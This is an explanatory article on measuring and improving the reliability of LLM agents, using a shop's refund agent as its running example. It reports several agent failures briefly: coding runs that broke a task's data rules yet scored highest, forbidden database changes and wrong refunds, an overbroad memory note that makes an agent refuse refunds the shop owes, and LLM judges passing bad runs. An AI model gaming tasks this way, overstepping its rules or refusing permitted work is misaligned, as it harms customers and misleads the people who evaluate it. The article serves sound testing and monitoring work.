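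The drawback of bunched errors is that a run that goes wrong may go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed, with no reliable way yet to predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that one error may not cause the next, because a difficult task could produce a cluster of errors by itself. Stopping a run at its first error would prevent many later errors if the first one causes them, but far fewer if the task is simply hard. For the shop, pⁿ is a reasonable first guess before any testing, but the success rate on whole refund cases is better evidence once the shop has measured it.

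### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a success rate measured on whole cases doesn't measure how consistently an agent handles the same task. Two refund agents could both succeed 80% of the time, even if Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any given task.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
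| pass@4: at least one of four runs succeeds | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4: all four runs succeed | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. For agent B, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴ and pass^4 is 0.8⁴. B is the better choice when a quick check can pick out a good result, such as a programmer's tests for the code. A is easier to manage in customer service because the shop can find out which cases it fails on, perhaps orders split over two parcels, and send them to staff, whereas B might fail on any case.

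Nobody knows a real agent's probability of success on a task, so testers have to estimate it. They run the task m times and count the successes, c. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimators, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The tester then averages the results over all tasks. With five runs, four successes and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.60. None contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1.

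Squaring the observed 80% would give 0.64 for pass^2, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, and the error can be large when k is large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used such a shortcut when testing agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks from business workflows. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75% because a task with 19 successes and one failure still contributes 0.95²⁰, or 0.36.

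Outcome consistency, the last row of the table, comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). A pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. A task's score is 1 minus the ratio of its variance to that maximum, or 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent's score is the average over its tasks. It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run and 0 if each task has an even chance of passing.

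The score depends only on agreement between runs, so an agent that refuses every valid refund gets a perfect 1. Using few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, agent B would score 0.49 on average instead of its true 0.36, because five runs sometimes agree by chance.

### How much repeated runs differ in practice

Developers often publish the score from a single run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs was counted, a gap as large as many of the improvements developers announce. Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread, and in one harness it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from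 31.4% to 20.4%. In the other harness, at temperature 1, the same model averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%.

Averages over many tasks can hide variation. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks, each model's mean score rose by 0.03 at most, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Yet of the 24 tasks with at least one pass in five repeats, only 12 passed every time. Variation also depended on the agent. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-Sol's results varied on 18% and Sonnet's on 46%.

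A company that tests agents on its own work may find larger differences between runs than between products. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its runs, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. When pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone who picked the top-scoring run without reading its code would have picked one that broke the rules.

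Agents' results seem to vary more on complex tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, found the most variation on tasks that span several applications and the least on simple operations within a single application. It attributes this to complex tasks requiring more decisions, which give runs more chances to diverge. On an expense claim, Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not repeat it. Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, so its results were consistent but poor.

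Recent models differ widely in consistency. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that many coding agents' scores fall by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of tasks at least once in 20 runs, but 17.60% in all 20 (pass^20). *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on changing web applications, found that the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though with only three runs each.

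Consistency also varies with the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analysis tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on tasks labelled "stop", so it never passed one of these tasks on one attempt and failed it on another. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was less consistent on "go" tasks. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and repeating the tasks showed that this was a persistent weakness rather than bad luck.

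### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest of these measurements and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, means failures do limited harm.

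The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

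Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, whose temperature users can't set. The team also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tool calls fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then judged from the records of the runs whether the agent had broken any rules.

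The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
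| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed names and formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
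| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher stated confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

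The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a good average.

### What the 15 models showed

Reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed. Across the 15 agents, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The same agent's scores can also differ greatly between the two benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

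All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the sequence. For instance, the refund agent might always use the lookup, policy and refund tools, but check the policy first in one run and the customer's order first in another. A change in sequence may be harmless, unless the agent issues the refund before checking the policy.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but several lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising because a failed tool, unlike a paraphrase, is a real obstacle. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The team suggests this is because τ-bench allows few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. A refund agent with three tools may benefit in the same way.

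Recent models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that had staff check only the refunds its agent was unsure about would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

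Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or lower, which means their violations averaged medium severity or worse on the team's scale.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their behaviour vary more. Consistent failure probably explains some of it too, because an agent that fails nearly every task has little room to vary. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest, at 0.55.

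The study uses one harness for each of its two benchmarks, and another harness could change the results. The 26 τ-bench tasks are a small sample. A language model judged safety, and temperature zero may make agents look steadier than they would be at the settings companies use. The team's first formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Princeton also reports that agents could find GAIA's answers, in a file within their reach or on public websites, until the team closed those routes. The published version corrects both problems, and the overall trend remained.

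### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Separate measures of reliability are useful while agents still make mistakes, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would be unnecessary for an agent that always succeeds, since it would be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

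The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the effect begins well before accuracy is perfect. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, however its failures are distributed. The disagreement is therefore about how high accuracy must be before unpredictable failures stop mattering. In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised high-stakes work, and doubted that agents based on language models were on course to reach it. At 99.9%, the shop would have about one failure in its 1,000 weekly requests, and could probably tolerate the $80 cost.

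The post also concedes that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. But it predicts that progress will flatten, with the step from 99% to 99.9% as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

Models released since the study give some support to the optimists. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has an average success rate of 46.28% and succeeds in all 20 runs on 11.75% of tasks, a measure called pass^20. GPT-6 Astra's figures are 58.31% and 46.89%. Average success rose by 12 points and pass^20 by 35, so consistency improved much faster than accuracy on these tasks. This is a single benchmark with a different measure, and it doesn't cover paraphrasing or confidence, but it is evidence against treating the slow progress of 2024 to mid-2026 as a fixed property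 of language models. Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^20 in the test, 47.53%, which means it still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

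## Testing, tracing and recovering runs that vary

A test for conventional software usually compares the program's result with one expected output. A test that required a lookup, an $80 refund and the message "Your $80 refund is on its way" would fail an agent that wrote "We've refunded your $80" or asked for a photo first. Developers who keep such tests will spend much of their time investigating false alarms.

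### Checks that allow for variation

Testers usually check what the run changed instead. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript (the record of the run) from the outcome (the state of the environment afterwards). A flight-booking agent may announce a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains the reservation. For the headphones, the test can query the payment records after the run and pass if they show exactly one refund of $80 to the card that paid for order A173.

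An agent can reach the correct final state through a bad run, for instance if it issues a refund before reading the policy and the policy happens to allow it. Developers can catch this by checking rules that every run must satisfy, such as that the policy lookup comes before the refund and that the refunds on an order never exceed its price. These checks don't require knowing the right decision in advance, so the shop can also run them on live cases.

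Anthropic sketches a refund test that combines several checks. By the end, the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. The agent must have verified the customer's identity, refunded at most $100 and sent a confirmation, all within ten turns. A language model grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly.

Such tests can still fail good runs. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Tests can also pass a bad agent if they include only cases that deserve a refund, because an agent that refunds everybody would get full marks.

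Even with good checks, a sound agent will sometimes fail. If it passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, it will pass all 50 in only 36% of attempts, so requiring every test to pass would block nearly two-thirds of acceptable releases. Developers can repeat the tasks and set a minimum success rate, but still stop a release immediately for some violations, such as paying the wrong person.

### How many runs a comparison takes

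A success rate from a few runs is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around it, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an update has made an agent worse, mainly uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. For a measured rate p over n runs, with z = 1.96, the interval is

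[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If the refund agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, the interval is 83% to 94%. If it succeeds in 20 of 20 runs, the interval is still 84% to 100%.

Comparing two versions takes many more runs. Suppose the current agent succeeds 90% of the time and the shop wants to know if an update lowers this to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power). The number of runs needed for each version is

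n = [1.96√(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.84√(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 685

Here 0.875 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. The two versions together need 1,370 runs. *AgentAssay* puts the cost of a run at $0.01 to $1.00, so the comparison would cost between $14 and $1,370.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, large changes take far fewer runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs per version, while detecting a rise from 30% to 80% takes about 15. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives that rise as a possible effect of one early prompt change. Anthropic's team could therefore start with about 20 queries, but a team checking small updates to a mature agent needs more.

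The formula also assumes independent runs. Repeating ten complaints 69 times each would give a precise success rate for those ten but a poor estimate of the rate across customers in general.

A sequential test saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* adapts the best-known version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, so it needs to test only the new one. The shop keeps a score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, and each success subtracts 0.057. If the score reaches 2.77, the shop stops testing and concludes that the rate has fallen to 85%. If the score drops to −1.56, it stops and concludes that the rate is still 90%. Seven straight failures or 28 straight successes from the start would end the test.

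On average, this takes about 125 runs if the rate is still 90% and 155 if it has fallen to 85%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 250 to answer the same question. The limits on the score matter because a tester who instead repeats an ordinary significance test after every run, stopping at the first alarming result, will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

The shop needs fewer runs if it gives both versions the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they differ then show which is better. Suppose the old version alone succeeds on 7% of tasks, the new version alone succeeds on 2%, and they agree on the rest. The difference is still five points, but about 280 tasks are enough, each run once per version. Using the same tasks helps because some are consistently easy and others consistently hard. If every task had the same chance of success, it would not reduce the number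 of runs needed.

McNemar's test is the standard test for such pairs. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that it treats each result as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much another run would differ. The difference can be large. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran an agent on 50 airline tasks, then again inside a wrapper that was supposed to change nothing. The average score was 0.36 both times, but seven tasks succeeded only in the first set of runs and another seven only in the second. Running each pair several times shows how much of any difference is due to chance.

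### What different evaluators miss

All these calculations depend on correctly separating successes from failures. A benchmark includes the right answer for each task, but a live service doesn't, so companies often have a language model read the transcript and pass or fail the run. Im tested how well this works on 2,160 runs, in which GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly handled 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with and without extra safeguards.

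Im scored every run in four ways. The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored answer. A model acting as judge, GPT-4.1 mini, evaluates the transcript, and a second version of the judge is also given the company's policy. The fourth evaluator is a simple program that checks the moment of commitment, when a change reaches the database, by comparing whether the task required a change with whether one happened.

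The judge passed 96% of the runs, while the built-in scoring passed 53%. Of the 1,007 runs that failed the built-in scoring, the judge passed 929. In one of those 929, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, but the conversation ended politely. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a run twice, so repeating its verdicts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand to find out which evaluator was right. They found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have, and 55 that were fully correct. The table shows how the evaluators did on these runs, with judges reading the full transcript.

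| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Check at commitment | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

A much stronger judge caught more of the forbidden changes, but when given the policy it also marked most of the good runs as failures. The commitment check's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it included an unexpected change, which is what the check looks for.

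A harder test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data or carried it out wrongly. The commitment check caught 24 of them, and the built-in scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs that the commitment check missed, the agent made a change that was due but got its content or timing wrong. In the shop, for example, the check would pass an $800 refund for $80 headphones. The built-in scoring ignores how the agent reached the final state. Im cites another study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was right.

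None of the four evaluators was good at detecting policy violations in general. They agreed with the annotators on an estimated 60% to 67% of runs, while labelling every run "compliant" would have matched the annotators on 69%. After meeting to align their criteria, the annotators agreed with each other on only 74% of runs.

Eleven forbidden changes are a small sample, and both annotators worked for the same organisation. Still, the gap between 96% and 53% is too large for a shop to rely on an untested judge. The shop could list the types of request that should lead to a refund, run the commitment check on every case, and add a separate check on the amount. A judge is more useful for tone and clarity, which can't be checked against a database, as long as people regularly compare its grades with their own.

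### What to record

When a check fails, the developer needs to find out where the run went wrong. Monitoring tools for conventional services rely heavily on status codes, such as the 200 that a web server returns after handling a request successfully. This code doesn't show whether the request was the right one. If the agent asks for a refund on order A137 instead of A173, the payment service can process the refund without error and return 200.

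*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. The patient is left without an appointment, even though every call may have succeeded.

To reconstruct such a decision, developers use tracing, which saves the input and output of each step under one identifier for the run. The trace must contain at least the following.

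| What the harness saves | What a developer can find out |
|---|---|
| The complete input to each model call, including retrieved documents | Whether the model received this year's refund policy |
| The versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, with the model's settings | Whether an update explains why two runs differ |
| The model's raw output and the tool call read from it | Whether the model or the parser got the amount wrong |
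| Each tool's arguments, result and time | What the order database contained at that moment |
| The affected data before and after each change | What the call really did |
| Retries, restarts and human approvals | Whether a second refund was a new decision or a repeat |

The trace has to cover the whole run, since late errors often come from earlier ones. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. In an illustrative refund log from Wang and colleagues, the payment tool rejects a call because a reason code is missing. An earlier entry with the same identifier shows that the policy-checking component had given the field a different name, so repairing the payment tool wouldn't help.

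Traces can also show that a safeguard is at fault. In one of Im's runs, a program that checked the agent's actions rejected a valid order change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status appeared at character 950 of the database's reply, but the harness had cut the reply to 800 characters before passing it on. The success rate alone could not have revealed this. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, increasingly reads transcripts as well as reporting pass rates, because a bug in a test can make an agent look less capable than it is.

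Many developers lack adequate traces, or did recently. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 38 practitioners, of whom 77% had trouble finding root causes and 60% said their analysis tools didn't meet their needs. Wang and colleagues now compare 17 such tools, so the supply has probably improved since. Detailed traces also raise privacy concerns because they store customers' messages and personal details. Anthropic says it monitors patterns in its research agents' decisions without monitoring the contents of individual conversations.

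### Replay and rerun

A trace shows what the model received and produced, but the developer may still need to test an explanation for a failure. Running the agent again on the same request often won't reproduce the failure.

In a full replay, the harness processes the model outputs and tool results saved in the trace, in their original order, without making any new calls. This repeats the failed run without moving money, so a developer can check whether a corrected parser reads the refund amount correctly. A replay can't show whether a new prompt would have led to a better decision, because the model's outputs come from the old run.

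A developer can test a prompt by calling the model again with the tool results recorded from an earlier run. This keeps the environment fixed while the model's choices vary, but it works only until the model requests something that wasn't recorded. If the agent looked up order A173 in the original run but asks for a photo in the new one, the developer has to simulate the result or end the test there.

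A fresh rerun calls the model and working tools, preferably connected to a test copy of the database. Many such reruns give a success rate, which replays can't do because replaying a successful run 100 times only repeats the same result.

### Resuming without paying twice

A run can also stop halfway because a server crashes or a tool times out. Restarting from the beginning wastes work and may annoy the customer, so the harness saves a copy of the run's state, called a checkpoint, after each step. After a crash, it continues from the latest checkpoint.

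An agent can repeat an action if the harness crashes after the action but before saving the checkpoint that records it. For example, if the payment service sends the $80 refund and the harness crashes before saving the confirmation, the latest checkpoint still shows the refund as approved but unpaid. The harness then requests it again, and the customer gets $160. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this kind of double payment in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents.

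The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) For the headphones, it works as follows:

1. The harness creates a key for this refund and saves it in a checkpoint, together with the exact call that the model chose.
2. It sends the call and the key to the payment service.
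3. The service pays $80 and stores the key with the result.
4. The harness crashes before it receives the result.
5. After restarting, the harness loads the checkpoint and sends the same call with the same key.
6. The service finds the key in its records and returns the first result without paying again.

The harness has to create the key, because a model that runs again after a restart may write a new reference number. Restored agents did this with payments in an experiment in *ACRFence* (2026). Every restored run produced a duplicate payment, while runs without a restore produced none. The key must also identify the particular refund, not just the order, because a customer who first gets the shipping cost back and later returns the headphones is entitled to two refunds on the same order.

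Saving the model's choice in step 1 means the harness doesn't have to call the model again after the crash. On a second call, the model might escalate the case instead, and an employee who saw an open case and no record of a refund might then pay the customer again, with a new key. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for how agents should stop and resume, and tests five frameworks against them. One of its remedies is to record actions that can't be undone and return the saved result when a resumed run reaches them again.

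The right response to an error depends on what the call does and why it failed. The harness can safely repeat an order lookup because the lookup changes nothing. If a refund call times out, the payment may have gone through, so the retry needs the same idempotency key to avoid issuing a second refund. If the service rejects a call because a field is missing, repeating the call will fail, so the model needs to see the error and correct the call. Anthropic found that telling its research agents when a tool was failing and letting them adapt worked surprisingly well, in combination with ordinary retries and checkpoints.

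### Actions that can't be undone

Loading a checkpoint restores the agent's state, but not the outside world. *Towards an Agent Operating System* sorts actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. The refund agent can reverse a change to an internal note. If it sends an unnecessary replacement, the shop can compensate by arranging a return, although this costs money and the customer has to cooperate. Sending an email is irreversible.

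Conventional systems often handle compensation with a saga, a sequence in which each step is paired with another that makes up for it, such as a return for a shipment. Programmers know the sequence, so they can write the compensating steps in advance. An agent's developer can prepare a compensating action for each tool but can't foresee every combination. Ge and colleagues describe a recovery manager that logs each tool's effects and then retries, finds an alternative or compensates. It works only if a suitable opposite action exists, and it sometimes relies on a language model to fill in the details.

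Wang and colleagues tested how much late repair can achieve. They had an agent carry out 32 tasks, including refunds, three times each, and deliberately corrupted one decision in 72 of the 96 runs. For example, the agent might update the wrong order. Each update left a permanent audit record, so correcting the order afterwards didn't erase the mistake.

| Intervention | Correct final result | No unsafe action | Both |
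|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Detection during the run, then repair | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% |

Repair after the run fixed nearly every final result but prevented none of the unsafe actions, so a test that checked only the final state would have rated the system almost perfect. Interrupting the run early prevented most of the unsafe actions. The detector found all 72 corrupted runs with no false alarms, but this was an easy test because the researchers had planted the faults themselves. The remaining failures came from irreversible actions that happened before the next check, so the system has to check such actions before they take effect.

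### Updating the software during a run

A developer can also break an unfinished run by updating the software. Suppose an agent waits two days for a customer's photo, and during that time the shop releases a new refund tool that requires a reason code. The saved conversation still contains the old tool's description, so when the photo arrives, the model may write a call without the code, which the new tool rejects.

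In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent plans a search and hands parts of it to other agents. The agents run almost continuously, so they can be at any point in their work when Anthropic updates the system. Anthropic therefore uses "rainbow deployments", keeping old and new versions running side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one.

For the refund agent, this could mean finishing each case on the version it started with and sending new cases to the updated version. The shop then has to keep the old tools working until the last old case closes. It also needs a way to apply urgent changes to every version at once. If it lowers the refund limit from $100 to $50 after a fraud, an old case shouldn't keep the old limit for another two days. Putting the limit in the payment service, outside the agent's versioned code, makes the new limit apply to every case immediately.

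### How much evidence comes from sustained use

Most research on these methods consists of short, controlled studies. Ge and colleagues identified 570 contributions, such as methods and tools, in 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. For 464 (81%), the best evidence was a laboratory benchmark, a simulation or another bounded test. Another 14 had evidence from real engineering work, and 23 (4%) had evidence from production use, observation over time or independent replication. The remaining 69 had at most a worked example.

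Even the 23 don't all show that a method keeps working over time. Some qualify because researchers tested the method in a live product, in two cases for only 15 days. The survey's main collection also leaves out unpublished company practice, so businesses may know more than the papers report.

In one of the longer studies, a four-month pilot of a tool called AgentEval, developers made 14 changes in response to its findings. Of 23 alerts about possible regressions, eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false.

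## How agents change in response to feedback

An agent's behaviour can change between the updates its developers release, because the software feeds the results of earlier actions back to the model. Suppose the refund agent refunds a $50 gift card, which the shop doesn't allow, and an employee tells it "never refund gift cards". The agent may still make the same mistake tomorrow, depending on where the system stores that instruction.

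### Four places to put a correction

A correction can affect only the current run, go into a memory that later runs use, become part of the agent's instructions, or change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Route | What goes in | What the system stores | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-run adaptation | Tool results, error messages and replies | The conversation so far | At the next model call | It disappears when the run ends |
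| Memory | The record of a finished run, with any feedback | Notes or past runs, outside the model | In later runs whose input includes the note | Delete or correct the note |
| Revised instructions or skills | Feedback from many runs, or a person's decision | A new version of the prompt, or of a skill (a document on how to do one kind of task) | In every run that uses the new version | Restore the old version |
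| Weight updates | Example answers, or scores for the model's own output | A new version of the model | When the operator deploys the new model | Redeploy the old model |

Every agent adapts within a run. If the payment service rejects the gift-card refund with an error message, the harness adds the message to the model's input, and the model can explain the rule to the customer. The next customer's run starts without that message, so the agent may well attempt a gift-card refund again.

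The system needs a memory to carry the lesson over to later runs. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with very long inputs, describes tools that let a model create, read, update and delete memory files, which persist across conversations. After the employee's correction, the model might write "Never refund gift cards" to such a file, and the harness would include the note in those later runs.

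This note is too broad. Another customer uses a gift card to buy headphones that arrive broken. The order record contains the words "paid by gift card", so the agent refuses a refund that the shop owes. The employee meant the note to cover only orders for gift cards, but it doesn't exclude orders paid for with them. The agent will keep refusing such refunds until somebody notices, which may take a while because a refused refund causes no error.

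The shop could instead edit the agent's instructions: "Do not refund purchases of gift cards. Treat orders paid for with a gift card like any other order." The change applies to every run that uses the new version, and a colleague can read it before it goes live.

To put the rule into the weights, a developer would train the model on examples of correct decisions about gift cards. Afterwards there is no written rule to inspect, so the developer has to test whether the model also refuses orders paid for with gift cards. Redeploying the old model would remove the rule and everything else the model had learned since.

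Most deployed agents adapt without changes to their weights. A company that uses another company's model can edit the agent's notes and instructions but usually has little or no control over the weights. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that LLM applications increasingly rely on changes to the model's input. They point out that people can read these changes and developers can reuse them with other models.

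### Learning from written lessons

Learning through text goes back to the early LLM agents. In Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), the model writes comments on a failed attempt and uses them when it tries again. ExpeL (Andrew Zhao et al., 2024) carries lessons over to other tasks. It keeps a list of rules, reviews the list against each successful run, and adds, edits or removes rules.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues developed this into a "playbook" of short entries. In separate calls, the same model attempts tasks, extracts lessons from the attempts and turns the lessons into entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. The researchers tested the method on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent's average score rose from 42.4% to 57.2%. It never saw the correct answers and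 learned from signals such as whether its code ran.

The method was less dependable when the task gave no such signals. On one financial test, labelling terms in company reports, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent learned as it went without the correct answers. On another, it rose from 67.5% to 78.5%. A refund agent often lacks clear signals too, because the payment service normally confirms a wrong refund just as it confirms a correct one. The shop therefore needs another source of feedback, such as employees who review a sample of decisions.

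Zhang, Hu and colleagues add memory entries one at a time because an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite its whole memory at every step, and a single rewrite can discard most of it. After 60 steps on AppWorld, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

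### When experience makes an agent worse

Repeatedly rewriting an agent's memory can also gradually worsen its performance. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

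Choosing puzzles the model had already solved may exaggerate the drop, because some of those successes could have been lucky. A larger test accounts for this by comparing average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles. Accuracy still fell, but by less, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do to its memory.

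| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| The model adds lessons and can see the old ones, but can't change them | 50.0% |
| The model adds and deletes lessons, but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| The model adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The system keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

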